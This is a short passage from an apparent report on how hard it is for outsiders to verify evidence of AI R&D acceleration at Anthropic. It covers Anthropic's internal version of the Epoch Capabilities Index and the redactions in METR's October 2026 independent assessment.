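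Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. The main published measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. Using that many tests may make false alarms less common than in Ho and colleagues' simulations, but only people with access can check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other AI developers.
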